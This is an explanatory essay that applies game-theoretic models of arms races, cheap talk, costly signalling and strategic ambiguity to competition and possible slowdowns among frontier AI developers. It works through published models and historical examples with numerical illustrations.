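# Strategic ambiguity about intentions and how rival AI developers respond to it

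## What rivals are uncertain about, and how that can change what they do

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving rivals unsure about one's aims or capabilities. Most thinking about it comes from the study of war and diplomacy, but companies that build advanced AI now face a similar problem. Whether a competitor says it will slow down or says nothing, the others have to decide how fast to develop their own systems without knowing what it will do.

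In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Competitive pressure here means the gain a developer expects from moving faster or spending more, given what it thinks rivals will do, so it depends on a guess about their plans. Those plans are hard to guess even when a rival speaks publicly. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a rival could take him at his word or give more weight to Karpf's (2026) point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time.

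### Intent, progress and resolve

A rival can be wrong about several different things, and the remedies differ.

Intent is what an actor would choose to do with its capabilities. A developer that would happily slow down if others did may own the same chips as one determined to win no matter what. Even an honest statement of this year's plans is weak evidence about next year's because, as the political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, and "minds can be changed".

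Rivals can also be uncertain about each other's capabilities and progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed, with a risk of disaster for both once the more advanced firm outruns safety research. If firms can keep new capabilities internal for a while before release, mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks the slowdown can build a longer lead before the other notices. Hidden progress has this effect in the model even though neither firm has secret aims.

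Rivals may also be uncertain about a developer's resolve, meaning how much it will put up with before it gives way. A company may sincerely plan to go slowly but drop the plan in the first quarter that a competitor takes its customers. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) treats an adversary's basic goals and its reading of the other side's resolve as two things that military policy can change. A policy that improves one may well damage the other. In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy (1983) likewise separates mistakes about capabilities from mistakes about intentions. Different kinds of mistakes can lead to war by different routes, including overconfidence, failed appeasement, arms races and preemption, which means acting sooner than one otherwise would so that the other side doesn't act first.

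Silence has several possible causes too. A company may simply be protecting trade secrets, without considering how rivals will interpret its aims. It may not have decided what to do, so there is no hidden plan to discover. Even a candid company can be undecided if its plan depends on others, as two of Amodei's three proposed steps do. Deliberate ambiguity differs from both because the company wants rivals to keep more than one possibility in mind.

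Creating ambiguity is harder than it sounds. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) uses the example of Saddam Hussein, who hid the truth about his weapons of mass destruction both in the early 1990s, when he had them, and in the late 1990s, when he did not. He had to do both, because if a ruler reveals his weapons whenever he has them, others will infer from his silence that he has none. By the same logic, a developer that publicises every slowdown cannot create much ambiguity by going quiet, since rivals will assume it is moving at full speed.

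### A game with two developers

A simple game shows exactly when a rival's intentions matter. It is Baliga and Sjöström's conflict game with the labels changed (they write µ for the gain written here as *g*). Two developers each choose once, simultaneously, whether to race or hold back. Racing lowers a developer's payoff by *c*. Racing while the other holds back also brings a gain of *g*. Holding back while the other races lowers the payoff by *d*. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

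| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 0 | −*d* |
| **Developer races** | *g* − *c* | −*c* |

Baliga and Sjöström read *d* as the motive of fear and *g* as the motive of greed. Keeping *c* at 0.5 and varying *d* and *g* produces three different situations, each with a traditional name.

| Case | *g* | *d* | Rival holds back: race or hold | Rival races: race or hold | Best choice |
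|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.05 | 1 | −0.45 or 0 | −0.5 or −1 | Do what the rival does |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 or 0 | −0.5 or −1 | Race either way |
| Chicken | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 or 0 | −0.5 or −0.3 | Do the opposite of the rival |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, which Jervis retells. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. All the hunters prefer the stag, but one who doubts the others will chase a rabbit himself. Developers with these payoffs would prefer not to race, and do so only because being left behind would be worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers race and each gets −0.5, although joint restraint would have given each of them 0. In chicken, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both, so a developer that is sure its rival will race does better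 by not racing.

Beliefs come in as follows. Let *p* be the probability that a developer puts on its rival racing. Racing earns (1 − *p*)*g* − *c* on average and holding back earns −*pd*, which makes racing better by

*g* − *c* + *p*(*d* − *g*).

More suspicion makes racing more attractive if *d* is larger than *g*, and less attractive if *g* is larger. In the first case, the two developers' choices are strategic complements, meaning that more effort by one side makes the other want to do more. In the second, they are strategic substitutes, and more effort by one side makes the other want to do less. The terms come from industrial economics, where Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, used them to work out when a firm gains or loses in one market by being aggressive in another, given how its competitors will respond. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* applies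 them to war and peace, using the stag hunt as the model of complements and chicken as the model of substitutes.

With the numbers above, a stag-hunt developer races once *p* passes about 0.47, and a chicken developer races as long as *p* stays below 0.6. In the prisoner's dilemma the advantage of racing grows from 0.3 to 0.5 as suspicion rises, but it never falls to zero, so no belief about the rival changes the choice. (It might change how hard the developer races, if the game allowed for that.)

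Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 65 per cent likely to race, and a statement of restraint lowers that estimate to 40 per cent. Without any misunderstanding, a stag-hunt developer that had been racing stops, while a chicken developer that had been holding back starts to race.

Doubts about a rival's progress, unlike doubts about its intent, mostly concern the size of *g* and *d*, because a developer that doesn't know how close its rival is can't tell how much it would lose by waiting.

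Game theorists call a player's private facts, such as its aims, costs or resolve, its type. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, both sides know *g* and *d*, but each knows only its own cost, *c*. If *g* is 0.05 and *d* is 1, a developer with a cost of 0.02 races whatever its rival does, one with a cost of 0.5 copies its rival, and one with a cost of 1.2 never races. A rival may be unable to tell the three apart. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives an AI example, in which a state is on the way to overwhelming superiority through AI. Only that state knows whether it is aggressive, meaning it would use its lead to violate a rival state's sovereignty, or restrained, meaning it would not.

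People disagree about which of the three cases AI development resembles. In July 2026, Axios described it as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma as the basis of the argument for racing toward artificial general intelligence, but rejects it because racing also endangers the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a similar argument by Katzke and Futerman, who call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In the model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, provided the risk of disaster is high relative to profits.

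Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest why the argument is hard to settle. In their model, developers can race or pace, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Only racing can last when the danger is low, and only pacing can last when it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, much as in a stag hunt. So the answer probably depends on how dangerous developers believe the technology to be. They disagree about that, so two competing companies may be playing different games.

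### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, add that the listener cannot verify it, but argue that it can still carry information. They imagine a job applicant, Sally, whose employer wants to put able people in a demanding job and less able people in an easier one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth about her ability, and the employer can reasonably believe her. If the demanding job pays more and nobody can monitor her performance, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, generalizes this second case, stating that talk is uninformative when the speaker always wants the same response.

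At first sight, the racing game is like Sally's better-paid job. In all three cases, a developer does better if its rival holds back, because it gains *g* if it races and avoids losing *d* if it holds back. The rival therefore seems to have no reason to believe anything the developer says.

Farrell and Rabin think a promise to hold back might work in the stag hunt. They call the promise self-committing, because if the rival believes it and holds back too, the speaker's best choice is to keep it. But it is not self-signalling, because a speaker who secretly planned to race would also want the rival to believe it. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought this made such promises worthless. Farrell and Rabin see his point but suspect that in practice talk would do a good deal to help the players cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is neither self-committing nor self-signalling.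 In chicken, a developer that wants its rival to hold back should announce that it will race, since promising restraint would not help.

In the model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), even diplomatic statements that are easy to make can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions. States in this model can respond to a threat by arming, finding allies or striking first, whereas most crisis models let them only stand firm or back down.

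A costly signal is an act or promise that an actor with other aims would not find worth imitating. The standard example is education. An able worker completes years of study that a less able one would not find worth the effort, so employers infer ability from education. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the leading state can choose a signal of any size before it gains its advantage, and the rival observes the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. The signal reassures the rival only to the extent that an aggressive state would have been unwilling to send it. Something like this is necessary because, as Baliga and Sjöström note, weapons inspectors can confirm that a country is unarmed but cannot verify its preferences, which a hawk can always misrepresent.

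### Jervis's two models

Scholars of war have long disputed whether states should try to reassure their rivals, and the dispute is usually framed in terms from a book Jervis published in 1976. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises the two positions. In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another, believing that this will improve its behaviour. The other state takes fright and becomes more aggressive, the first concludes that it was too mild, and a minor difference grows into a major confrontation. In the deterrence model, the mistake is appeasement: one state makes concessions, and the other decides that threats work and demands more.

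Jervis's 1978 article gives an example of each error. During the 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt threatened by it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. His remark did not allow for an innocent state that was merely afraid. This mistake starts spirals, and it is easy to make in a security dilemma, where the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite error. They treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

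The two models fit the game fairly well. The frightened state in the spiral model behaves like a stag-hunt player, and the state that exploits concessions behaves like a player in chicken. Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War* makes a related distinction between preemptive wars, which states start because they fear the other side will strike, and opportunistic wars, which they start because striking first would win. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) offers some formal support, using a model in which an outside extremist sends a public message to two opponents. A hawkish message makes both more hawkish under strategic complements, while under strategic substitutes a dovish message softens one and makes the other more hawkish.

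The fit has limits. Glaser complains that the two models leave out states that are greedy and insecure at once, and an AI company could easily be both. A developer in the prisoner's dilemma does not belong in the table below either, since it will race whatever anyone says. For the rest, the effect of a statement depends on who hears it:

| | Fearful rival (races only if it expects others to race) | Opportunistic rival (races only if it expects others to hold back) |
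|---|---|---|
| **Statement of restraint** | Calms it: the rival sees less danger of being left behind and can hold back | Emboldens it: the rival sees an open field and races |
| **Statement of ambition** | Alarms it: the rival races so as not to be left behind | Discourages it: the rival expects a costly contest and holds back |

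## The view that uncertainty about aims drives races and clear statements calm them

Some scholars of conflict believe that most rivals race only out of fear, because they expect others to. On this view, two sides unsure of each other's aims can end up in a race that neither wanted, and a side that makes its peaceful aims clearer will usually calm its rival. The idea goes back at least to Thucydides, who wrote that the growth of Athenian power, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. Baliga and Sjöström describe how diplomats exploited that fear. Envoys from Corcyra told the Athenians that the frightened Spartans were already preparing for war, so Athens should move first. Envoys from Corinth scolded the Spartans for letting Athens grow stronger. Both cities came to expect war before it began.

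### Fear of the other side's fear

The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether perfectly rational people could fall into this trap. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) looked for a "multiplier" effect, by which a slight chance of attack would grow as each side came to fear the other's fear. The subject became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be happy to let him. But if the burglar suspects that the householder is about to shoot, or merely that the householder expects him to shoot, he has a reason to fire first. Schelling thought that business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the firm's money face the same problem.

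In Schelling's first model, fear of attack either adds nothing to the original danger or leads both players to attack. Each player gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Each player also has a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. If that probability is 0.2 for both, restraint is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 0.8 for one player, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too. The outcome switches when the probability reaches 0.5. Schelling got something more like a multiplier only in a later model, where each side adjusts how readily its warning system sounds the alarm, and a more sensitive system on one side tends to make the other side's more sensitive too.

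Schelling concluded that a country may have good reasons to hide its plans, but if it is not planning a surprise attack, it should want its enemy to know that. He saw this idea as the unorthodox part of the American "open skies" proposal of 1955, under which each side would let the other look for itself.

Jervis found a real example of a planner reasoning his way into a race. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It recommended building, but did not consider the possibility that neither would build. Jervis also noted that talk can make matters worse. In the stag hunt, a hunter who voices doubts about his companions makes them more likely to leave their posts, which gives him a better reason to leave his own.

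### Greedy states and security seekers

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that such spirals, which scholars have often blamed on psychological bias, can also arise between unbiased states. His model contains greedy states, which want war, and security seekers, which want peace. A state is unsure which kind its rival is and what the rival believes about it. Because of this second doubt, a state that sees its rival building weapons cannot tell whether the rival is greedy or just afraid. It reasonably becomes more suspicious, even though the rival may have been arming only because it was suspicious itself.

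Suspicion can also fall in Kydd's model, because a security seeker that trusts its rival can show its aims by not building arms. This is especially likely if the state is weak or if arming or war would be expensive for it. But Kydd wrote that a concession of no military importance would be cheap talk, and that an aggressive state would make it just as readily. So he accepts that uncertainty about aims drives races, but not that a statement alone can calm them.

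*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) describes a simple version of the security dilemma in which players are either "normal", preferring to answer restraint with restraint, or "bad", meaning always aggressive. Normal players can hold back as long as each puts the chance that the other is bad below a cutoff. With the payoffs of the earlier stag hunt, the cutoff is again about 0.47, so a 5 per cent chance that the other player is bad would not prevent restraint.

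Both sides have to pass this test. Suppose everyone knows that one player is normal, but that player strongly distrusts its opponent. It will race, and the opponent, knowing this, will race too, even if it is also normal. An AI developer that somehow proved its own good intentions would therefore gain little if it still strongly distrusted its rival.

### A race that almost nobody wants

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed how a much smaller doubt can be enough. Instead of two kinds of player, they assume a continuous range, from those that find racing almost free to those that find it very expensive. In the notation used earlier, everyone knows the gain *g* from racing alone and the loss *d* from being left behind, but a developer's cost of racing, *c*, is private. A developer that expects its rival to race with probability *p* races if

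*c* ≤ *g* + *p*(*d* − *g*).

Let *g* be 0.05 and *d* be 1, and suppose first that a rival's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.25. Developers with costs below 0.05, who make up 4 per cent of possible rivals, race whatever they expect others to do. Since everyone can work this out, *p* must be at least 0.04, which raises the cutoff to 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95, or 0.088. Developers with costs between 0.05 and 0.088 would have held back against a rival certain to do the same, but now they race too, bringing the share of racers to 7 per cent and raising the cutoff again. Each round adds only 76 per cent as many new racers as the round before, so the total settles at about 17 per cent. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no developer would do better by changing its own choice.

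If costs instead run only from 0 to 0.9, just under 6 per cent of developers are committed racers, not many more than before. But each round now adds about 6 per cent more racers than the round before did, and the process continues until everyone is racing.

| Round of reasoning | Share racing, costs from 0 to 1.25 | Share racing, costs from 0 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed racers only | 4.0% | 5.6% |
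| 1 | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 13.5% | 38.3% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 81.3% |
| 12 | 16.2% | 100% |
| End point | 16.7% | 100% |

The developers reason through all the rounds before anyone spends any money. In the second case, nearly nine in ten pairs of developers contain no committed racer. Both developers in such a pair still race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

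The two cases differ because in the first, a fifth of developers have costs above 1 and would never race, which stops fear from spreading further. If the highest possible cost, *c̄*, is larger than *d*, the share that races is *g*/(*c̄* − *d* + *g*). This is 17 per cent when *c̄* is 1.25, 33 per cent at 1.1 and 50 per cent at 1.05. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many rivals would never race, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that for AI companies.

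The 2004 paper itself leaves out players that would never race, by assuming that *c̄* is below *d*. Its central result uses what the authors call the multiplier condition:

*F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for all *c* ∈ [0, *c̄*],

where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a player's cost is *c* or less. If the condition holds, then for any gain from racing alone, however small (µ > 0 in their notation), the only equilibrium is one in which every type races. The reason is that each type prefers to race once it expects all the types with lower costs to do so. When costs run evenly from 0 to 0.9, *F*(*c*)*d* is about 1.11*c* and the condition holds. When they run to 1.25, it is 0.8*c* and the condition fails.

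The condition can also fail because eager racers are rare. Suppose that costs still run up to 0.9 but bunch toward the top, with *F*(*c*) = (*c*/0.9)². Only 0.3 per cent of developers are then committed racers, and there is an equilibrium in which hardly anyone else joins them. (There is also one in which everybody races, as there always is when no player would refuse to.)

"Uncertainty about aims" must therefore include uncertainty about how strongly ordinary rivals are tempted to race. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a security seeker in Kydd's model ignores a sufficiently small chance that its rival is greedy. Players in their own model race because they also have this further uncertainty. If everyone knew that ordinary developers had costs close to 0.5, a few committed racers would not lead the others to race. A company's general assurance that it means well might do little to reduce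 this uncertainty, but details of what would tempt it to speed up could do more.

The spiral also requires the distrust to be mutual. Suppose costs range from 0 to 0.9 and one developer's cost became public knowledge. If that cost was above about 0.10, as it would be 89 per cent of the time, there would be an equilibrium in which that developer held back and its rival raced only if the rival was a committed racer. This is probably the model's best argument for openness, since one side can break the spiral without learning anything new about the other. But the cost has to be public knowledge, so it isn't enough for a developer to claim that its cost is high.

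Lowering *d*, the loss from being left behind, reduces racing even if nobody learns anything. With costs from 0 to 0.9, cutting *d* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share that races from 100 per cent to 11. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and illustrated this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for a troublemaker to show its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and could not safely wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs. A developer that could catch up quickly after falling behind would be in something like Britain's position.

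### Whether talk can help when everyone wants the same answer

If developers race out of fear, the obvious remedy is to tell each other that they would rather not race. Aumann's objection, mentioned earlier, is that the listener learns nothing from this, because a developer planning to race also wants its rival to hold back and would say the same.

Baliga and Sjöström accept much of this view. In the simplest case where messages are informative, developers with costs below some threshold would say "Hawk" and the rest would say "Dove". They prove that under the multiplier condition, a race would still follow with certainty. Saying "Hawk" would reveal a strong inclination to race and frighten the listener into racing. Low-cost developers would therefore say "Dove" instead, unless "Dove" was no better at preventing a race.

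Their answer to Aumann is that all players want a conversation to make the other side hold back, but some also badly want to learn from it what the other side will do, so that they can do the same. A committed racer has no use for that information. A developer with a high racing cost has little use for it, because it will hold back unless it is almost sure that its rival will race. The developers in between care most, since they lose a good deal by guessing wrong in either direction.

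The paper therefore constructs an equilibrium with three groups. The "very tough", who have the lowest costs and include all the committed racers, say "Dove". The "fairly tough" say "Hawk". The "normal" types, who have the highest costs, say "Dove". The table shows the results.

| | Rival very tough ("Dove") | Rival fairly tough ("Hawk") | Rival normal ("Dove") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough ("Dove")** | Both race | Both race | Races alone |
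| **Fairly tough ("Hawk")** | Both race | Neither races | Both race |
| **Normal ("Dove")** | Rival races alone | Both race | Neither races |

Two developers that both say "Hawk" do not race each other, because committed racers never say "Hawk" and each developer can therefore infer that the other will match its restraint. A fairly tough developer says "Hawk" because it then always ends up doing the same as its rival, and it accepts more races in exchange. If it said "Dove", it would have to either gamble that the other Dove was harmless or race against everybody. A normal developer says "Dove" because saying "Hawk" would get it into races with all the Doves, who are the majority. Very tough developers also say "Dove", so that they can race alone against normal developers that believed them.

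Normal developers know this and still hold back after both sides send Dove messages. Fear spread earlier because each type worried about types slightly keener to race than itself. A Dove message rules out the fairly tough, so a normal developer who receives one has only the very tough to worry about. If they are rare enough, holding back is worth the risk.

As *g* shrinks toward zero, and the committed racers disappear with it, the chance that neither side races provably approaches 1. Solving the model's equations for costs between 0 and 0.9 and *d* = 1 shows roughly how quickly. Without talk, both sides would race every time in all three rows.

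| Gain from racing alone, *g* | Committed racers | Neither races | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6% | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 82% | 15% | 3% |

Talk helps a lot, but with these numbers it comes close to ending the problem only when committed racers are extremely rare. It also leaves some restrained developers exposed. In the first row, one side races alone almost a third of the time. Baliga and Sjöström show that some of this exposure is unavoidable, because committed racers would never identify themselves, although every type still expects to do better with talk than without it.

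The result is also awkward for anyone who wants clear statements. Both the gentlest and the most dangerous developers send the calming message here, so someone who hears "Dove" doesn't know which kind is speaking. Aumann was right about that message taken alone, and it becomes useful only because other developers are willing to say something less friendly.

The paper gives historical examples of all three groups. Hitler was an insincere dove when he signed a naval agreement in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. In 1940 Goebbels boasted that the western powers had let Germany slip through the "risky zone" while it armed. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere doves when they agreed the test ban treaty of 1963. Ronald Reagan was a hawk who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with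 it. These cases illustrate the groups but don't test the theory.

The theory also does not predict that players will find the helpful equilibrium. Another equilibrium always exists in which everyone ignores the messages. In a second informative equilibrium, the chance that neither side races approaches only about a half as *g* shrinks. Laboratory games are a better guide to what people do with such messages.

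Baliga and Sjöström say that cheap talk cannot be the solution if the danger comes from false alarms, as it might between nuclear powers with unreliable radar. And if *g*, the gain from racing alone, is large, the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma, in which talk does nothing. Their conclusion would therefore not reassure a developer that expects most of the market to go to whichever company first reaches some level of capability, because for that developer *g* is not small. They also acknowledge that they assume mutual distrust causes conflict, so they cannot settle the dispute with deterrence theorists, who blame conflict on aggressors that nobody has deterred.

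### Misread signals and unseen rivals

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, everyone hears messages correctly and each side chooses only once whether to race. Acemoglu and Wolitzky relax both assumptions, though their players observe actions rather than promises. They begin by letting one player move first. With the stag-hunt payoffs used above, a normal first mover can tolerate a 50 per cent chance that its rival is bad, compared with 47 per cent when both move at once. This small improvement disappears if the rival mistakes restraint for aggression one time in twenty.

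The larger benefit of moving first is that it can eliminate the equilibrium in which both sides race. That equilibrium always exists when they move at once, because each will race if it expects the other to. It disappears when the first mover is rarely misread and doesn't distrust its rival too much, because the first mover then knows that a normal rival will see its restraint and respond in kind.

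In a repeated game, the outcome depends heavily on whether players know how others have interpreted their actions. If a player holds back, its rival sees this as aggression, and both know about the mistake, two normal players eventually learn to trust each other. If only the rival knows what it saw, the first player meets hostility that it can't explain and may conclude that the rival is bad. Conflict can then become permanent. Kydd argued from a one-shot model that tragic conflicts between security seekers should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in a repeated game such conflicts can remain quite likely even when misreadings are extremely rare.

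At the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, an international security conference, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said that his country's policy on Taiwan had not changed but that China's apparently had. His Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, said that the mainland was not the one changing the status quo. Wei also said that China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, which the Americans took as an escalation and the Chinese regarded as a restatement of existing policy. Both men spoke clearly, but they disagreed about what the status quo was, and clearer statements would not have resolved that. A developer that announces a slowdown could face the same problem if its rivals disagree with it about how fast it was moving before. It would probably learn more about that disagreement by talking to them than by making a second announcement.

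Guessing at what the other side thinks may itself add to the danger. Kuusela and Roy (2024) reach that conclusion in *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* for imaginary civilisations that struggle to read each other's intentions and could destroy one another pre-emptively.

All this work assumes that the players know who the other players are. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, drops that assumption to study the "Dark Forest" argument that a civilisation should destroy any other it detects. An agent has found another nearby and must decide whether to strike it, work with it or leave it alone, while others it hasn't noticed may be watching. Dam asks for the highest probability of one of these others acting at which the agent can still rely on the choice that was best with only two players. In one worked case, where the partner always returns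 cooperation, the limit is about 46 per cent. It rises to 85 per cent if the agent can assume that unseen parties will never help it.

These figures are for an agent that cares only about its own survival, so they don't apply to companies. The underlying worry still applies, because two developers that have fully reassured each other may still race if they suspect that a third has a secret project. Schelling had considered a milder version, in which the third party is a known danger. He agreed that threats from elsewhere make two rivals less willing to lower their guard, but thought they could still gain by lowering it somewhat toward each other. He gave the example of two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, who are both safer if they agree to be a little slower to shoot, even though there may well be a burglar about.

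## The view that ambiguity holds rivals back

Doubt can also make a rival cautious. A country that might have weapons is a riskier target than one that certainly has none, so a weak country may be able to protect itself by keeping its enemies unsure. The economists Baliga and Sjöström, who showed in 2004 how a small doubt about aims can set off an arms race, make the fullest case for this view in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). They argue that secrecy about weapons can substitute for having them. Even the country kept unsure may gain, because it ends up facing fewer weapons.

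Baliga and Sjöström's argument goes against the usual case for inspections, which is the basis of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). In an earlier model by Sobel, doubt helped weak countries and hurt strong ones, but the model treated each country's weapons as fixed. Baliga and Sjöström instead let the weak country decide whether to arm.

### Who knows what

In their model, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that has none yet. The small power may be "normal" or, with a small probability, "crazy", meaning it might share its weapons with terrorists. Which type it is counts as soft information, because no inspector can verify it. Whether the small power has weapons is hard information, which inspectors can establish cheaply and without error.

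The big power has a secret of its own, which is how much it would gain from an attack. It may be any of three types:

| Big power's type | Small power has no weapons | Small power has weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Opportunist | Attacks | Leaves it alone |
| Hawk | Attacks | Attacks |

The big power may begin by sending a message, which doesn't directly affect either side's payoffs. The small power then decides in secret whether to try to build weapons, finds out whether the attempt worked, and chooses whether to let inspectors in. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

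A small power can deter opportunists by showing its weapons, as long as the big power still thinks it is probably normal, which the last column of the table assumes. If the big power became convinced that the small power was crazy, opportunists would attack, and so would some doves. Showing weapons could convince it, because a crazy country values keeping its weapons more than a normal one does and so gains more from preventing an attack. The risk of seeming crazy gives armed countries a reason to stay silent, and their silence protects the unarmed ones. Baliga and Sjöström call the result "deterrence by doubt", a phrase that originally described Saddam Hussein's policy.

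### Why secrecy can mean fewer weapons

The model has more than one equilibrium because whether showing weapons looks crazy depends on what everyone expects. In the full disclosure equilibrium, every country with weapons shows them, so refusing reveals that a country has none. In the full ambiguity equilibrium, no country ever admits inspectors.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the two differ. Suppose an attack reduces the small power's payoff by 10, having weapons restores 4 of that, and arming always succeeds but reduces the payoff by 3. The big power is a dove with probability 0.4, an opportunist with probability 0.5 and a hawk with probability 0.1. The chance of attack is therefore 0.6, or 0.1 if the big power knows that the small power has weapons.

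With disclosure, the country's expected loss from arming is 3.6, which is 3 for the weapons plus a 0.1 chance of losing 6. Its expected loss from staying unarmed is 6, so it arms. With secrecy, the big power cannot see the weapons, so the chance of attack stays at 0.6. Arming would now raise the expected loss from 6 to 6.6, so the country doesn't arm. Hidden weapons limit the damage from an attack, as visible ones do, but they don't frighten off opportunists. In this example, limiting the damage saves 2.4 on average, less than the 3 the weapons cost.

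Secrecy benefits only the big power. The small power expects to lose 6 with secrecy, rather than 3.6 without it. Doubt doesn't deter the big power either, because it can calculate that the small power is unarmed.

Doubt appears when arming is cheap enough to be tempting. A country that keeps its weapons secret breaks even on them when the chance of attack is

*k*/(*σγ*),

where *k* is the cost of arming, *σ* is the probability that it succeeds and *γ* is the amount that weapons recover in an attack. In the case above this is 3/4, which is more than the actual chance of 0.6. If arming cost only 2, the break-even chance would be 0.5. A big power that was sure the country had no weapons would then attack with probability 0.6, and the country would arm. If the big power was sure that it had weapons, the chance would fall to 0.1 and the country would save its money. Neither certainty can last.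 In equilibrium the country arms just often enough to put off some of the opportunists, and the chance of attack settles at 0.5. An unarmed country is now safer than it would be if the truth came out.

Even so, the small power would do better if it could arm openly. In this model, it gains from ambiguity only if its weapons programme has a real chance of failing, because disclosure would then expose it to attack whenever the programme failed. Suppose that arming costs 0.5 and works half the time, and that most opportunists are so weakly tempted to attack that a 50% chance of facing weapons would deter them. The last row of the table shows the result.

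| Cost of arming | Chance it works | Chance of attack with secrecy | Expected loss with secrecy | Expected loss with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Critics of such models sometimes object that governments don't choose at random whether to build a bomb. Baliga and Sjöström reply that the big power will be just as unsure if the small power arms only when the cost is low, as long as only the small power knows that cost.

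### Which big powers want inspections

Hawks and doves both prefer secrecy to inspections. A hawk will attack and a dove won't, whatever the inspectors find, so both care only about making the small power less likely to arm, which secrecy does.

Opportunists would act on what the inspectors found. Under full ambiguity, the more strongly tempted opportunists attack and sometimes face weapons, while the others sometimes spare countries that have none. Inspections would prevent both mistakes but lead to more arming, so opportunists would gain from them only if programmes often fail. In the first two rows of the table, every country would arm under disclosure and the inspectors would always find weapons, so even opportunists would prefer secrecy.

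Whether a big power prefers inspections or ambiguity depends on the break-even chance. If it is very high, normal countries stay unarmed even when everything is visible, and the conventional case for inspections is right. If it is very low, they will probably arm anyway, so at least some opportunists want inspections. In between, all types of big power can prefer ambiguity. Baliga and Sjöström explain the gain from ambiguity as a kind of commitment. A big power that discovers a country is defenceless cannot trust itself not to attack, but if it never inspects, it has in effect promised not to single out defenceless countries.

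When the types disagree, a third equilibrium, called mixed inspections, is possible. Opportunists in the middle of the range send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections. The small power responds by trying to arm, and shows its weapons if it succeeds. Doves, hawks and the remaining opportunists send a conciliatory message. A normal small power then arms less often and reveals nothing. As in the 2004 paper, the types in the middle sound toughest because they have the most use for information.

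The hawks in this equilibrium lie by sending the conciliatory message, because a country that knew it faced a hawk would arm. The message therefore works only if the share of hawks among hawks and doves is below the break-even chance of attack. With 10 per cent hawks and 40 per cent doves, that share is 0.2, so the last row of the table would narrowly pass this test.

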